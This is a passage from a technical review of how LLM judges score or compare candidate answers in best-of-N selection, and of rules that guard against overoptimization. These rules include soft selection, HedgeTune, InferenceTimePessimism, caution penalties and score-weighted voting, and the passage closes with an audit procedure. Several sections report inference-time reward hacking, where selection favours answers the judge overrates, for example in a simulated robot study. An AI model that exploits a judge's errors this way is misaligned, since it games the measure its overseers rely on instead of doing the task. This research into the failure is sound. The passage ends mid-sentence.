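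His best-of-4 tests gave conflicting results:

| Test | Judge named | Size | Recovery, single scores | Recovery, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of two | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Best of four, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Best of four, full tournament | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Best of four, full tournament | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |

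The full tournaments also used 2.4 times as many tokens as single scores for GPT-4.1-mini and 2.1 times for GPT-5. Limiting the tournaments to four comparisons per prompt gave recoveries of 14.5% and 73.2%, still lower than with single scores.

The first test may have changed the judge as well as the question. The main benchmark's scores probably came from GPT-4.1-nano, a much weaker model than GPT-5. The tournament results support this, because GPT-5's single scores recovered 80% there, while the single scores in the main benchmark recovered only 21%. If the 7,000 pairs used the old scores and GPT-5 made the new comparisons, much of the jump from 21% to 61% came from a better judge. GPT-5 probably supplied the labels too, which would favour its comparisons further.

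The 7,000 pairs also include 500 easy ones, each with a deliberately unhelpful answer. Without them, recovery would be roughly 15% for scores and 58% for comparisons, so the easy pairs explain little of the difference between the two methods. Both published figures equal twice the pairwise accuracy minus one (2 × 0.806 − 1 = 0.612), a formula that gives the recovery only if every pair has the same gap in quality. The comparisons were more accurate on larger gaps, so weighting pairs by their gap would probably raise the 61%.

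The second test is the weakest. Only 0.02% of prompts had all six comparisons, and if the data are the same 7,000 pairs, there were fewer than two comparisons per prompt. Even a perfect judge would recover only 55% under the normal model with one comparison between two randomly chosen candidates. A recovery of 51% from so little data suggests that the pairs were not a random sample, in which case the choice of pairs may have contributed to the result.

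Under the normal model, each of the tournaments' recovery figures has a standard error of roughly 6 to 8 percentage points, so chance could explain much of either gap. With six calls per prompt, the judge saw each pair in only one order, so any preference for the first or second position remains in the results. Win counts can also tie. If no candidate beats all three others, at least two share the lead with two wins each.

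Asking a judge to compare two candidates with the same score helps if it picks the better one more than half the time. If a judge's scores already separate the candidates, as GPT-5's apparently did, there are few ties to break. GPT-4.1-mini's result is harder to explain, because it tied 58% of pairs in Landesberg's test of five judges. Its comparisons may be little better than guesses when it gives both candidates the same score.

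### Comparisons on code and maths

Singh and colleagues found clearer gains by spending a limited number of comparisons selectively. Their method starts with random pairs, then gives each candidate that still has too few matches an opponent with a similar score. Once every candidate has had a minimum number of matches, it sorts them all by results so far and compares neighbours, as a Swiss chess tournament does. In each match, the judge rates both candidates from 1 to 10, and a win counts for more when the ratings are further apart:

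$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,\tau\right)$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings, $v_{ij}$ is 1 if i wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses, and τ is a small minimum weight. The candidate with the highest μ wins. The method uses between N and 3N comparisons, so 16 candidates need at most 48, compared with 120 in a full tournament.

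On 300 bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, with eight candidate fixes for each, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a working fix 33.3% of the time when it compared fixes with each other and 28.3% when it scored each fix separately. Taking the first fix worked 26.3% of the time. On programming-contest problems with 16 candidates each, comparisons raised the success rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 66.1% to 73.3%.

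In those tests, single scoring used one call per candidate and comparisons used up to three. The team also ran tests in which both methods had the same total number of calls, including those that generated the candidates. With 64 calls, a small Qwen model averaged about 45% on code with comparisons and 33% with single scores. But the single-score system used its extra calls on more candidates and still scored each one only once, so these results don't show whether averaging several scores per candidate would have closed the gap.

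### Position and style

A judge can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, swapping the order, and combine the results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows that accuracy depends on how the results are combined. Suppose the judge gives A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first, but only 40% when B comes first. Taking a verdict from each call gives each answer one vote, so they tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, averaging the probabilities instead of combining separate verdicts raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, with ties counted as half correct in both cases.

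Swapping the order of two answers can't remove a judge's preference for style, and comparing them side by side may strengthen it. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on 319 pairs in which one answer followed the instructions and the other only looked better, and on 358 ordinary pairs from RewardBench's chat section. The table shows how often each judge preferred the right answer.

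| Judge | Misleading pairs, single scores | Misleading pairs, comparison | Ordinary pairs, single scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

For all four judges, comparing answers worked better than scoring them on ordinary pairs but worse on misleading ones. The loss on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points for the weakest judge to 2 for the strongest, and all four models are now old, so a current judge may lose very little. But as N grows, best-of-N selection favors answers that the judge overrates, and the misleading pairs resemble those answers.

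Judges often choose an answer even after correctly identifying its flaws. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong choice, and 64 of them correctly described the weaknesses of the chosen answer. In other cases, the explanation missed the flaw. When a prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose a long list of applications over a single clear example. Its explanation praised the list's breadth but missed that the prompt asked for only one example.

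The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge write a separate assessment of each answer and then compare the two answers with both assessments in view. This raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the misleading pairs from 36.1% to 54.2%, but GPT-4o's only from 85.9% to 86.2%. For N candidates, PREPAIR needs only N extra calls, because the system can reuse each candidate's assessment in every match.

### Getting finer scores from one call

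A language model produces a score by assigning a probability to each possible number. Most systems keep only the most likely one. The mean of the distribution uses all of them:

$$\bar S = \sum_k k\,P(\text{score}=k)$$

In an example from Wang and colleagues, the judge's most likely score is 5 for both answers, but the mean scores are 3.84 and 3.31, so the mean separates the answers without another call.

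The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across four judge models, several forms of judging and two collections of human preferences. When judges gave single scores from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Almost all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the right answer had the higher mean score 72% of the time. Replacing a coin flip with a 72% chance on 17% of pairs accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points.

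Widening the scale from 9 points to 99 was no substitute. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. Llama's tie rate fell from 35% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed.

Having the judge write out its reasoning before scoring usually reduced these gains, because the judge settled on one line of argument and its score distribution narrowed. With single scores on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points using the mean score and 1.4 points using the most likely score. Landesberg found a similar effect on 300 prompts: asking the judge to think step by step lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%, though a difference of about 12 prompts could be chance. Neither result shows whether the effect holds for newer models trained to reason at length before they answer.

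Taking the mean requires access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Those probabilities can also be badly overconfident, even when they put candidates in a useful order. In 490 of Landesberg's comparisons, when the token probabilities gave the first answer an average 98% chance of being better, it was better only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability in words reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.12.

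### What repeated calls can and can't fix

Another way to get finer scores is to call the judge several times, with some randomness in its output, and average the results. This removes only the part of the error that changes from call to call. If that part has variance v², and the part that stays the same for a given candidate has variance b², then after M calls

$$r = \frac{\sigma_O}{\sqrt{\sigma_O^2 + b^2 + v^2/M}}$$

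where $\sigma_O$ is the spread of quality, as before. If all three variances are 1, the within-prompt correlation r is 0.58 with one call and 0.67 with five, and no number of calls can raise it above 0.71.

Landesberg scored 500 prompts five times per candidate. The share of prompts with a tie for the top score fell from 99% to 29%.

| Method | Calls per prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One score per candidate | 4.0 | 48.4% |
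| Adaptive | 7.7 | 51.0% |
| Five scores per candidate | 20.0 | 51.4% |

The starting accuracy is much higher than the judge's top-1 accuracy of 31.6% on the full benchmark, so it probably measures something else, and only the changes are informative. Using five scores raised accuracy by 3 points, or 15 prompts, which may be partly chance. Breaking most of the ties thus improved the choices only slightly, as one would expect if most of the judge's error repeats on every call.

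The adaptive version scores every candidate once and stops if the leader is ahead by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it scores the top two again, up to three times each in total. Landesberg reports that it uses 23% as many calls as the full version, but this counts only the calls beyond the first four. Counting all calls, it made 7.7 on average instead of 20, or 39%. The maximum is eight, so it hardly ever stopped early, and it made fewer calls because it did not rescore the other two candidates. This is risky when three or four candidates tie for the top score, because it then rescores only two of them.

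Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, measured how much error remains after many calls. For each pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, let p be the probability that the whole scoring procedure fails to put the correct one ahead. They split it as

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

and call the first term squared bias and the second variance. If p is 0.3, the terms are 0.09 and 0.21. Averaging more calls makes the procedure's orderings more consistent, so p moves towards 0 or 1 and the variance disappears. Pairs for which p reaches 1 are wrong every time, and more calls can't help them.

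In tests on maths, code and puzzles, variance kept falling as the team did more judging, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, the team estimates that bias would make up 91 to 99% of the remaining error. Their measure counts a tie as an error, so some of the early fall in bias may come from averaging, which breaks ties. The models were judging their own answers, and a preliminary test suggests that using a different model as the judge can reduce the bias.

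### Judging in small groups

Buvanesh and colleagues also propose SCORPIO, a method between comparing pairs and ranking the whole list. It shuffles the N candidates into groups of K, has the judge score the candidates in each group together, and repeats this M times with new groups. The candidate with the highest average score wins. Reshuffling helps because a mediocre candidate may score well in a weak group. The method takes MN/K calls, so three rounds for 128 candidates in groups of four take 96 calls, compared with 384 to score each candidate alone three times.

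One study compared judging candidates in groups of four with repeated single scores and with Singh and colleagues' tournament, using 128 candidates per problem and measuring total cost in dollars. On maths and puzzles, the groups' best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better alternative, and they matched that alternative's best result at 17 to 41% lower cost. On code, all three methods reached about the same accuracy. Groups of eight reduced variance faster but increased bias on code, perhaps because the judge had too much to compare at once.

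The two teams disagree about whether to pair candidates carefully or at random. Singh and colleagues' tournament reached 76.3% on 131 coding problems, compared with 72.5% for random pairs, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing produced a consistent ranking with less computation, though matching similar candidates sometimes produced less bias.

A stronger judge did not remove the limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight candidates for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs for agents, and its success rate levelled off about 9 points below coverage. It read summaries of the candidates, which may have left out some of the evidence it needed.

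A judge can rank a whole list in a single call. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank six or seven answers at a time and checked the order of each pair within the list. On MT-Bench, it got 86.8% of pairs right, compared with 83.2% for the mean of single scores. Asking it to write out every pairwise comparison before the list lowered this to 83.7%. But the direct list was the most affected by the order in which the answers were shown, and the team didn't measure how often the judge ranked the best answer first. A system that uses lists should shuffle the candidates and average over at least two orders.

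### Choosing a form

How well a judge does with one form of question only partly predicts how well it does with another. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked the same judges by single scores and by comparisons on 100 pairs of conversations, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. The table below suggests a form to try first in each case. Most rows rest on one or two papers, so it is worth testing the suggested form against plain single scores on labelled prompts, with the same budget for each.

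| Task and judge | N | Form to try first | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers, capable judge | 2 | Compare in both orders and average | 2 |
| Tight budget, scores that rarely tie | 4 to 16 | Single scores | N |
| Small judge with token probabilities | Any | Mean of the score distribution, without written reasoning | N |
| Scores that often tie at the top | 4 to 16 | Single scores, then repeated scores for all joint leaders | N, plus 2 or more per joint leader |
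| Short answers, capable judge, very tight budget | Up to 7 | Whole list in shuffled order | 1 per order |
| Code, capable judge | 8 to 16 | Swiss tournament | N to 3N |
| Maths or puzzles, many candidates | 32 or more | Random groups of four, M rounds | MN/4 |
| Strict instructions, polished but wrong answers likely | 2 to 8 | Single scores, or separate assessments followed by comparisons | N, or N plus the comparisons |

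## How to choose a rule other than taking the highest score

However a system queries its judge, some wrong candidates will score too high, and taking the highest score will select them. Other rules spread the choice over several candidates, lower some of their scores, count how many agree, or use a second judge. Each rule guards against a particular kind of error but can select a worse candidate when the judge was right.

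Suppose a maths problem has the six candidates below and the correct answer is 18. Unusualness measures how much a candidate differs from the generator's ordinary answers.

| Candidate | Final answer | Score | Unusualness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| B | 18 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| C | 18 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| D | 24 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| E | 24 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| F | 24 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Best-of-N selection returns A, which is wrong.

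### Soft selection

Soft selection draws one candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores:

$$P(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda S_j}}$$

At λ = 0 the rule picks at random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. It guards against a few overrated candidates with the highest scores. In the example, the chance of a correct pick is 33% at λ = 0, 46% at λ = 5 and 16% at λ = 20.

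For a fixed set of candidates, expected quality changes with selection strength λ at a rate equal to the covariance of score and quality, with each candidate weighted by its probability of selection. At λ = 0, all candidates have equal weight, so if score and quality are positively correlated within a prompt, a small increase in λ gives better expected quality than choosing at random. At high λ, nearly all the weight is on the few highest-scoring candidates, so the correlation across all candidates is no longer enough to tell whether increasing λ further would help.

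If the judge's errors are independent normal noise, the highest-scored candidate has the highest expected quality, so soft selection, which sometimes picks a lower-scored candidate at random, loses some of the gain. Even when top scores are unreliable, a random draw can't do better on average than picking the candidate with the highest expected quality. A team with enough labels could estimate the average quality at each score and pick the candidate with the highest estimate, which may not have the highest score. Soft selection is a hedge for teams that distrust the top scores but can't tell which ones are wrong.

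Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested it on simulated robot arms. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and the judge, a physics simulator, predicted the result of each and scored it for safety and progress. The robot carried out part of the chosen sequence before the system chose again. The researchers put known errors into the simulator and ran 60 tasks ten times each. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of runs safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

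| Error in the judge's simulator | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft | Violations, best of 75 | Violations, soft | Soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 16 |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 8 |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 2 |

No single setting was best for both measures under every error. The gains are also uncertain. Each completion rate comes from 600 runs, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the runs are independent. And the best of the four settings tested will look good partly by chance.

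With no errors in the simulator, best-of-75 completed 49.8% of runs safely. Soft selection did better than that under two of the three errors. If that isn't chance, soft selection was compensating for something besides the added errors. The scores covered only the next five control steps, so the highest-scored movement was not always the best one for finishing the task.

Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every movement that the judge predicted would be unsafe. When object positions were noisy, the number of decisions that still led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. No rule that relies only on the judge's predictions can catch a violation the judge fails to predict. Changing the weights on safety and progress raised safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50 in one group of tasks, but made results worse overall when the simulated arm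 responded too weakly.

### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, which uses labelled answers to choose the strength of selection. It replaces each judge score with its percentile u, from 0 to 1, among the generator's answers. In best-of-n, the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$. If O(u) is the average quality at percentile u, expected quality stops changing with n where

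$$\int_0^1 O(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

HedgeTune solves this equation for n and rounds the result. A similar equation gives the best λ for soft selection. The method guards against overoptimization and needs pairs of scores and labels, but no access to the generator. Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so a team with many prompts should compute percentiles within each prompt.

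For some judges, expected quality under best-of-n has more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it can have at most one, which would make the solution easy to find. Suppose the 60% of answers with the lowest scores are wrong, the next 35% are right, the next 4.99% are wrong and the top 0.01% are right. The success rate is 35% with one candidate, 70% with five, 2% with 100 and 95% with 30,000, so the curve turns twice. A solution to the equation could be the worst n, so a team should plot the whole curve as well as solving for n.

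The same researchers propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. For a given average judge score, it stays almost as close to the generator's own distribution as any method can, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 above the minimum.

In practice, Best-of-Poisson is only a slight improvement on best-of-N. With an average of ten candidates, it returns an answer at the 90.1st percentile of judge scores on average, with a KL divergence of 1.32. Ordinary best-of-9 reaches the 90th percentile with a divergence of 1.31. The advantage is that μ can take any positive value, while N must be a whole number. Best-of-Poisson doesn't correct the judge's errors, and quality can still peak and then fall as μ grows.

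Khalaf and colleagues first tested these methods on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the judge exact except among the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more candidates, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10% higher quality than best-of-N with the same number of candidates. They then trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one and had them score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In cases where quality under best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, tuned soft selection kept it at its peak. In cases where higher scores from the small model always meant lower quality, the best setting was λ = 0.

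A team that can choose N gets much of this benefit with less compute by setting N to the value where the true quality of the selected answer peaks. Soft selection is more useful when N is fixed for another reason.

### Limiting how far selection can move

Under best-of-N, a rare answer with an inflated score can become up to N times as likely as it was under the generator. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, sets this limit separately from N. It works in three steps:

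1. Draw N candidates, score them, and find the threshold c at which the average of max(0, $S_i$ − c) equals a chosen number β.
2. Go through a set of candidates in the order drawn, and accept each with probability max(0, $S_i$ − c)/(R − c), where R is the highest possible score.
3. Return the first candidate accepted. If none is, return one more draw from the generator.

The algorithm needs only samples and scores. In the six-candidate example with β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.475. An accepted candidate is then A with probability 40%, B or C with probability 58%, and D with probability 2%. The odds rise linearly with the score, not exponentially as in soft selection, so an extreme score has less influence. No answer can become more than (R − c)/β times as likely as it was before selection, and drawing more candidates doesn't loosen this limit.

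The protection greatly lowers the success rate if the judge is right about a rare answer. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is correct, and the judge scores it 1 and all others 0. With 10,000 candidates, Best-of-N succeeds almost every time. With β = 0.1, InferenceTimePessimism succeeds about 1.1% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Its success rate would approach 100% with more candidates only if β were 0.001 or less.

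Huang and colleagues compared InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using the four reward models and the Phi-3-Mini generator described earlier. It had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the weakest judge, OASST, on GSM8K, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With Llama-RM, where best-of-N did not lower accuracy, InferenceTimePessimism was slightly worse than best-of-N on all three sets.

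The comparison favours the new rule, because the team reported results for the rule's best β but fixed N at 8,192. The team's theory predicts that the rule has little advantage over best-of-N with a well-chosen N when answers are simply right or wrong, and a larger advantage when the quality of the reasoning also counts.

### Marking down unusual answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative. It restrains all rare, high-scoring answers alike, including those that are unusual because they are better. Their alternative, called caution, gives each candidate its own penalty:

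$$\text{adjusted score} = S_i - \kappa\,\alpha_i$$

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty and $\alpha_i$ measures how unusual the candidate is. Caution trains a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to a score. The network's squared error is $\alpha_i$, which is larger for answers unlike its training examples. Caution therefore penalizes answers unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. With κ = 0.5, the adjusted scores in the example are 0.65 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.725 for C, so the system correctly picks B.

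Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the judge, and trained the small network only on GSM8K problems. They also tried ignoring the judge's score and picking the least unusual candidate.

| Task | Highest score, best N | Highest score, N = 512 | Caution, N = 512 | Least unusual, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
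| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-N even at best-of-N's best N, which is stronger evidence than beating it only at N = 512. On the two harder sets, caution with 512 candidates did worse than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, and ignoring the judge did better than both. On those sets, the judge's scores made wrong answers more likely to be chosen, and the penalty didn't correct this.

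Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one case that Yu and colleagues describe, the judge ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't give its final number in the required format. In another case, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. A simple format check might achieve part of the gain.

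Small networks that predicted the reward model's features more accurately led to slightly worse choices of answer, probably because they predicted the features of unusual answers well too. The objection to InferenceTimePessimism also applies to caution. If the generator rarely solves a problem, a correct solution may be unusual, and the penalty will lower its score.

### Voting

When a program can check whether candidates' final answers match, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, agreement between candidates is extra evidence that an answer is correct. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to use this agreement. Let $n_a$ be the number of candidates with final answer $a$, and $\bar S_a$ their average score.

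- Majority voting picks the answer with the largest $n_a$ and needs no judge.
- Score-weighted voting picks the answer with the largest total score, $n_a\bar S_a$.
- Pessimistic verification picks the answer with the largest $\bar S_a - \alpha\ln N/(n_a+1)$, which penalises answers that few candidates support. The researchers set α to 0.5.

In the example, majority voting picks 24, the answer three candidates share. Score-weighted voting correctly picks 18, whose scores total 1.65, compared with 1.35 for 24 and 0.95 for 12. Pessimistic verification also picks 18, with 0.53 to 0.50 for 12.

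Both combined rules reduce the risk of choosing a single overrated candidate, because one candidate can't easily outweigh a group. Montgomery and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and used it to choose among 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model.

| Rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
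| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Score-weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

On the three maths sets, the judge alone did worse than majority voting, but combining the two did slightly better than majority voting did. AIME, a school maths competition, has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 2.5 points is less than one problem. The researchers' narrow error margins account for the random choice of 32 solutions, but not for the choice of problems. The more persuasive evidence is that both combined rules beat majority voting on all four sets.

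The judge was also fast, because it returns a score without writing out any reasoning. Scoring 32 solutions took 1.7 seconds, compared with 24 minutes to generate them. A larger judge that wrote out its reasoning took 57 minutes to check each solution twice. That judge gave better results only when the time allowed per problem exceeded about 22 minutes.

Majority voting picks a shared wrong answer whenever it is more common than the right one. Score-weighted voting can correct this. With many candidates, it picks the right answer over a wrong one if the right answer's share of candidates times its average score is higher. If the wrong answer is twice as common, the right one needs more than twice the average score. With pessimistic verification, the right answer only needs a higher average score when there are many candidates, because the penalty on each answer shrinks as more candidates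 give it. But if the judge rates the shared wrong answer at least as highly as the right one, neither score-weighted voting nor pessimistic verification can correct the majority.

The result of score-weighted voting also depends on the scale's zero point. Adding 1 to every score in the example raises the total for 18 to 3.65 and the total for 24 to 4.35, so the wrong answer wins. Many reward models learn only from differences between scores, so their zero point is arbitrary. Calibration can therefore change the result of a weighted vote, even though it doesn't reorder candidates and so can't improve a best-of-N choice.

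### How the rules fare when the judge is wrong in other ways

So far the correct answer has been 18, which favors rules that discount an isolated high score. The next table shows each rule's chance of success on the same six candidates if a different answer is correct.

| Rule | 18 is correct | 12 is correct | 24 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Highest score | 0% | 100% | 0% |
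| Soft selection, λ = 5 | 46% | 43% | 11% |
| InferenceTimePessimism, β = 0.2 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| Caution, κ = 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority voting | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Score-weighted voting | 100% | 0% | 0% |

If 12 is correct, candidate A is a good but unusual answer that the judge correctly scored highly, and both the cautious rule and majority voting reject it. If 24 is correct, the judge scored the common answer too low, and only majority voting reliably selects it. The scores are the same in all three cases, so a team needs labelled prompts to learn which case is most common in its own system.

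### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A team can also use a cheap judge for most prompts and send the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. The gain from sending a prompt is at most the expected regret of the cheap judge's choice:

$$\text{expected regret} = P(\text{wrong choice}) \times \text{average loss when wrong}$$

Sending the stronger judge the prompts where the top two scores are closest can miss the prompts where it would help most. A small gap may mean that the candidates really are almost equal, so a wrong choice loses little. Suppose one prompt has a narrow gap, a 45% chance of a wrong choice and a loss of 0.02 if it is wrong. Another has a wide gap, a 20% chance of a wrong choice and a loss of 0.30. The expected regrets are 0.009 and 0.06, so the stronger judge could gain over six times as much on the prompt with the wider gap.

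Landesberg found that the gap between the top scores only weakly predicted which prompts would benefit. This is probably in large part because ties made the gap zero on almost every prompt.

Uncertainty about the scores worked better. The width of a confidence interval, or the disagreement between repeated scorings, correlated at about 0.26 with the gain from sending a prompt, and captured 26% of the value of perfect routing. Width reflects how much quality a mistake would lose, as well as how likely the mistake is. Suppose two candidates have equal scores, and the uncertainty about each one's quality is normal with standard deviation τ. A perfect judge would then improve on a random choice by 0.56τ on average. That is 0.03 if τ is 0.05 and 0.11 if τ is 0.20, although the score gap is zero in both cases.

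Capturing 26% still misses most of the value, and getting intervals or repeated scores takes extra work. Landesberg considers a random choice of prompts a strong baseline when the stakes are low. Sending a random fifth of prompts to the stronger judge captures, on average, a fifth of the total gain it offers, so a routing signal has to beat that figure by enough to justify the extra work.

### What each rule needs

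| Rule | Labels | Access | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft selection | To set λ | Scores | Almost none |
| Best-of-Poisson | To set μ | Samples and scores | None beyond the candidates, whose number varies |
| InferenceTimePessimism | To set β | Samples and scores | Many candidates if β is small, roughly in proportion to R/β |
| Caution | To set κ, but none to train the small network | The reward model's internal features | Training the network, then about as much again as scoring |
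| Majority voting | None | Final answers that can be matched | None, and no judge calls |
| Score-weighted voting | To check the zero point of the scores | Final answers and scores | Almost none beyond scoring |
| Routing to a stronger judge | To test the signal | A second judge | Uncertainty estimates, plus the stronger judge on some prompts |

Caution is impractical when a team can reach the judge only through a provider's interface, because providers rarely expose the internal features it needs. For answers that can be matched, score-weighted voting is the easiest alternative to test first. For open-ended answers, the first step is to choose N well, because much of the reported gain from several of these rules comes from comparing them with best-of-N at an N far larger than the one where it performs best.

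## How to audit a judge before using it to choose

A judge's recovery, the best N and the best selection rule all depend on the generator and the prompts, so a team has to measure them on its own system. In an audit, the team has the judge choose among candidate responses to a sample of real prompts, then compares the judge's choices with reference labels.

1. State the decision. Write down the generator, N, the form of judging, the selection rule and the smallest gain in quality that would pay for the extra candidates. Setting that minimum first prevents the team from adjusting it to fit the results.
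2. Sample prompts at random from real use. If an important kind of prompt is rare, sample more of it and give each of those prompts less weight in the averages.
3. Draw candidates with the generator, settings and N that the system will use. Don't add deliberately bad answers or answers from other models.
4. Get a reference label for every candidate from people or a model that can't see the judge's scores, and show them the candidates in shuffled order.
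5. Run the judge and compute recovery, top-1 accuracy, within-prompt correlation and tie rate. Also compute the gain over a random pick in the units of the label.
6. On the same prompts, compare the judge with a random pick, a majority vote if answers can be matched, and a stronger judge.
7. Decide by comparing the gain, with its margin of error, to the minimum from step 1.

### Mistakes that make a judge look better than it is

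Labellers who see the judge's scores tend to shift their labels towards them, which inflates the agreement the audit is supposed to measure. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found this kind of anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions, though specialists may resist it better. The scores also need to be hidden from a stronger model that supplies the labels, because *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that earlier scores influence language-model judges too.

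Ties can cause a less obvious error. When several candidates share the highest score, many programs pick the first one listed. If the data file lists the best candidate first, a judge that gives every candidate the same score will appear to have 100% recovery. The audit should instead credit the judge with the average label of the candidates tied for the top score.

Some judge calls also return no usable score. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made 55,536 requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, 752 replies hit the length limit without giving a rating. The researchers dropped a prompt from the analysis if any of its candidates had no score at all. A deployed system can't drop a user's prompt, so its audit should apply the same fallback for missing scores that the system will use.

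### What to compare the judge with

A majority vote is worth including as a baseline even if the team doesn't plan to use one, because it shows whether the judge improves on a method that needs no judge.

A more elaborate judge may not choose better on a particular task. Iyengar tested a combined score from Weaver, a system that pools many weak judges. On the 500 MATH problems, picking the candidate with the highest combined score succeeded 86 to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for picking among candidates that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, the combined score succeeded about 43% of the time, less than the 46 to 49% from a single judge call per candidate.

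### Intervals and sample size

An audit of 500 prompts with four candidates each has 2,000 labels but only 500 choices, and candidates for the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. Treating the labels as independent would therefore make the results look too precise. The usual solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. Each repetition draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats and keeping each prompt's candidates together, and computes recovery on that sample. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval for recovery.

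Recovery is the judge's gain divided by the best possible gain, so both have to be recomputed for each resample. Comparing two judges means computing the difference in their recovery on each resample. This difference can often be estimated more precisely than either judge's recovery, because prompts where both judges pick the same candidate contribute nothing to it.

With labels for all 5,000 prompts in his main benchmark, Landesberg obtained an interval for recovery of 18.8% to 23.2%, about 2 points either side. With labels for 492 of them, the interval was 17.3% to 29.1%, about 6 points either side. The second interval also drew on judge scores for the unlabelled prompts, so an audit with only 492 prompts would be slightly less precise. Scaling the full-data interval by the square root of the sample size gives these approximate margins for audits with four candidates per prompt:

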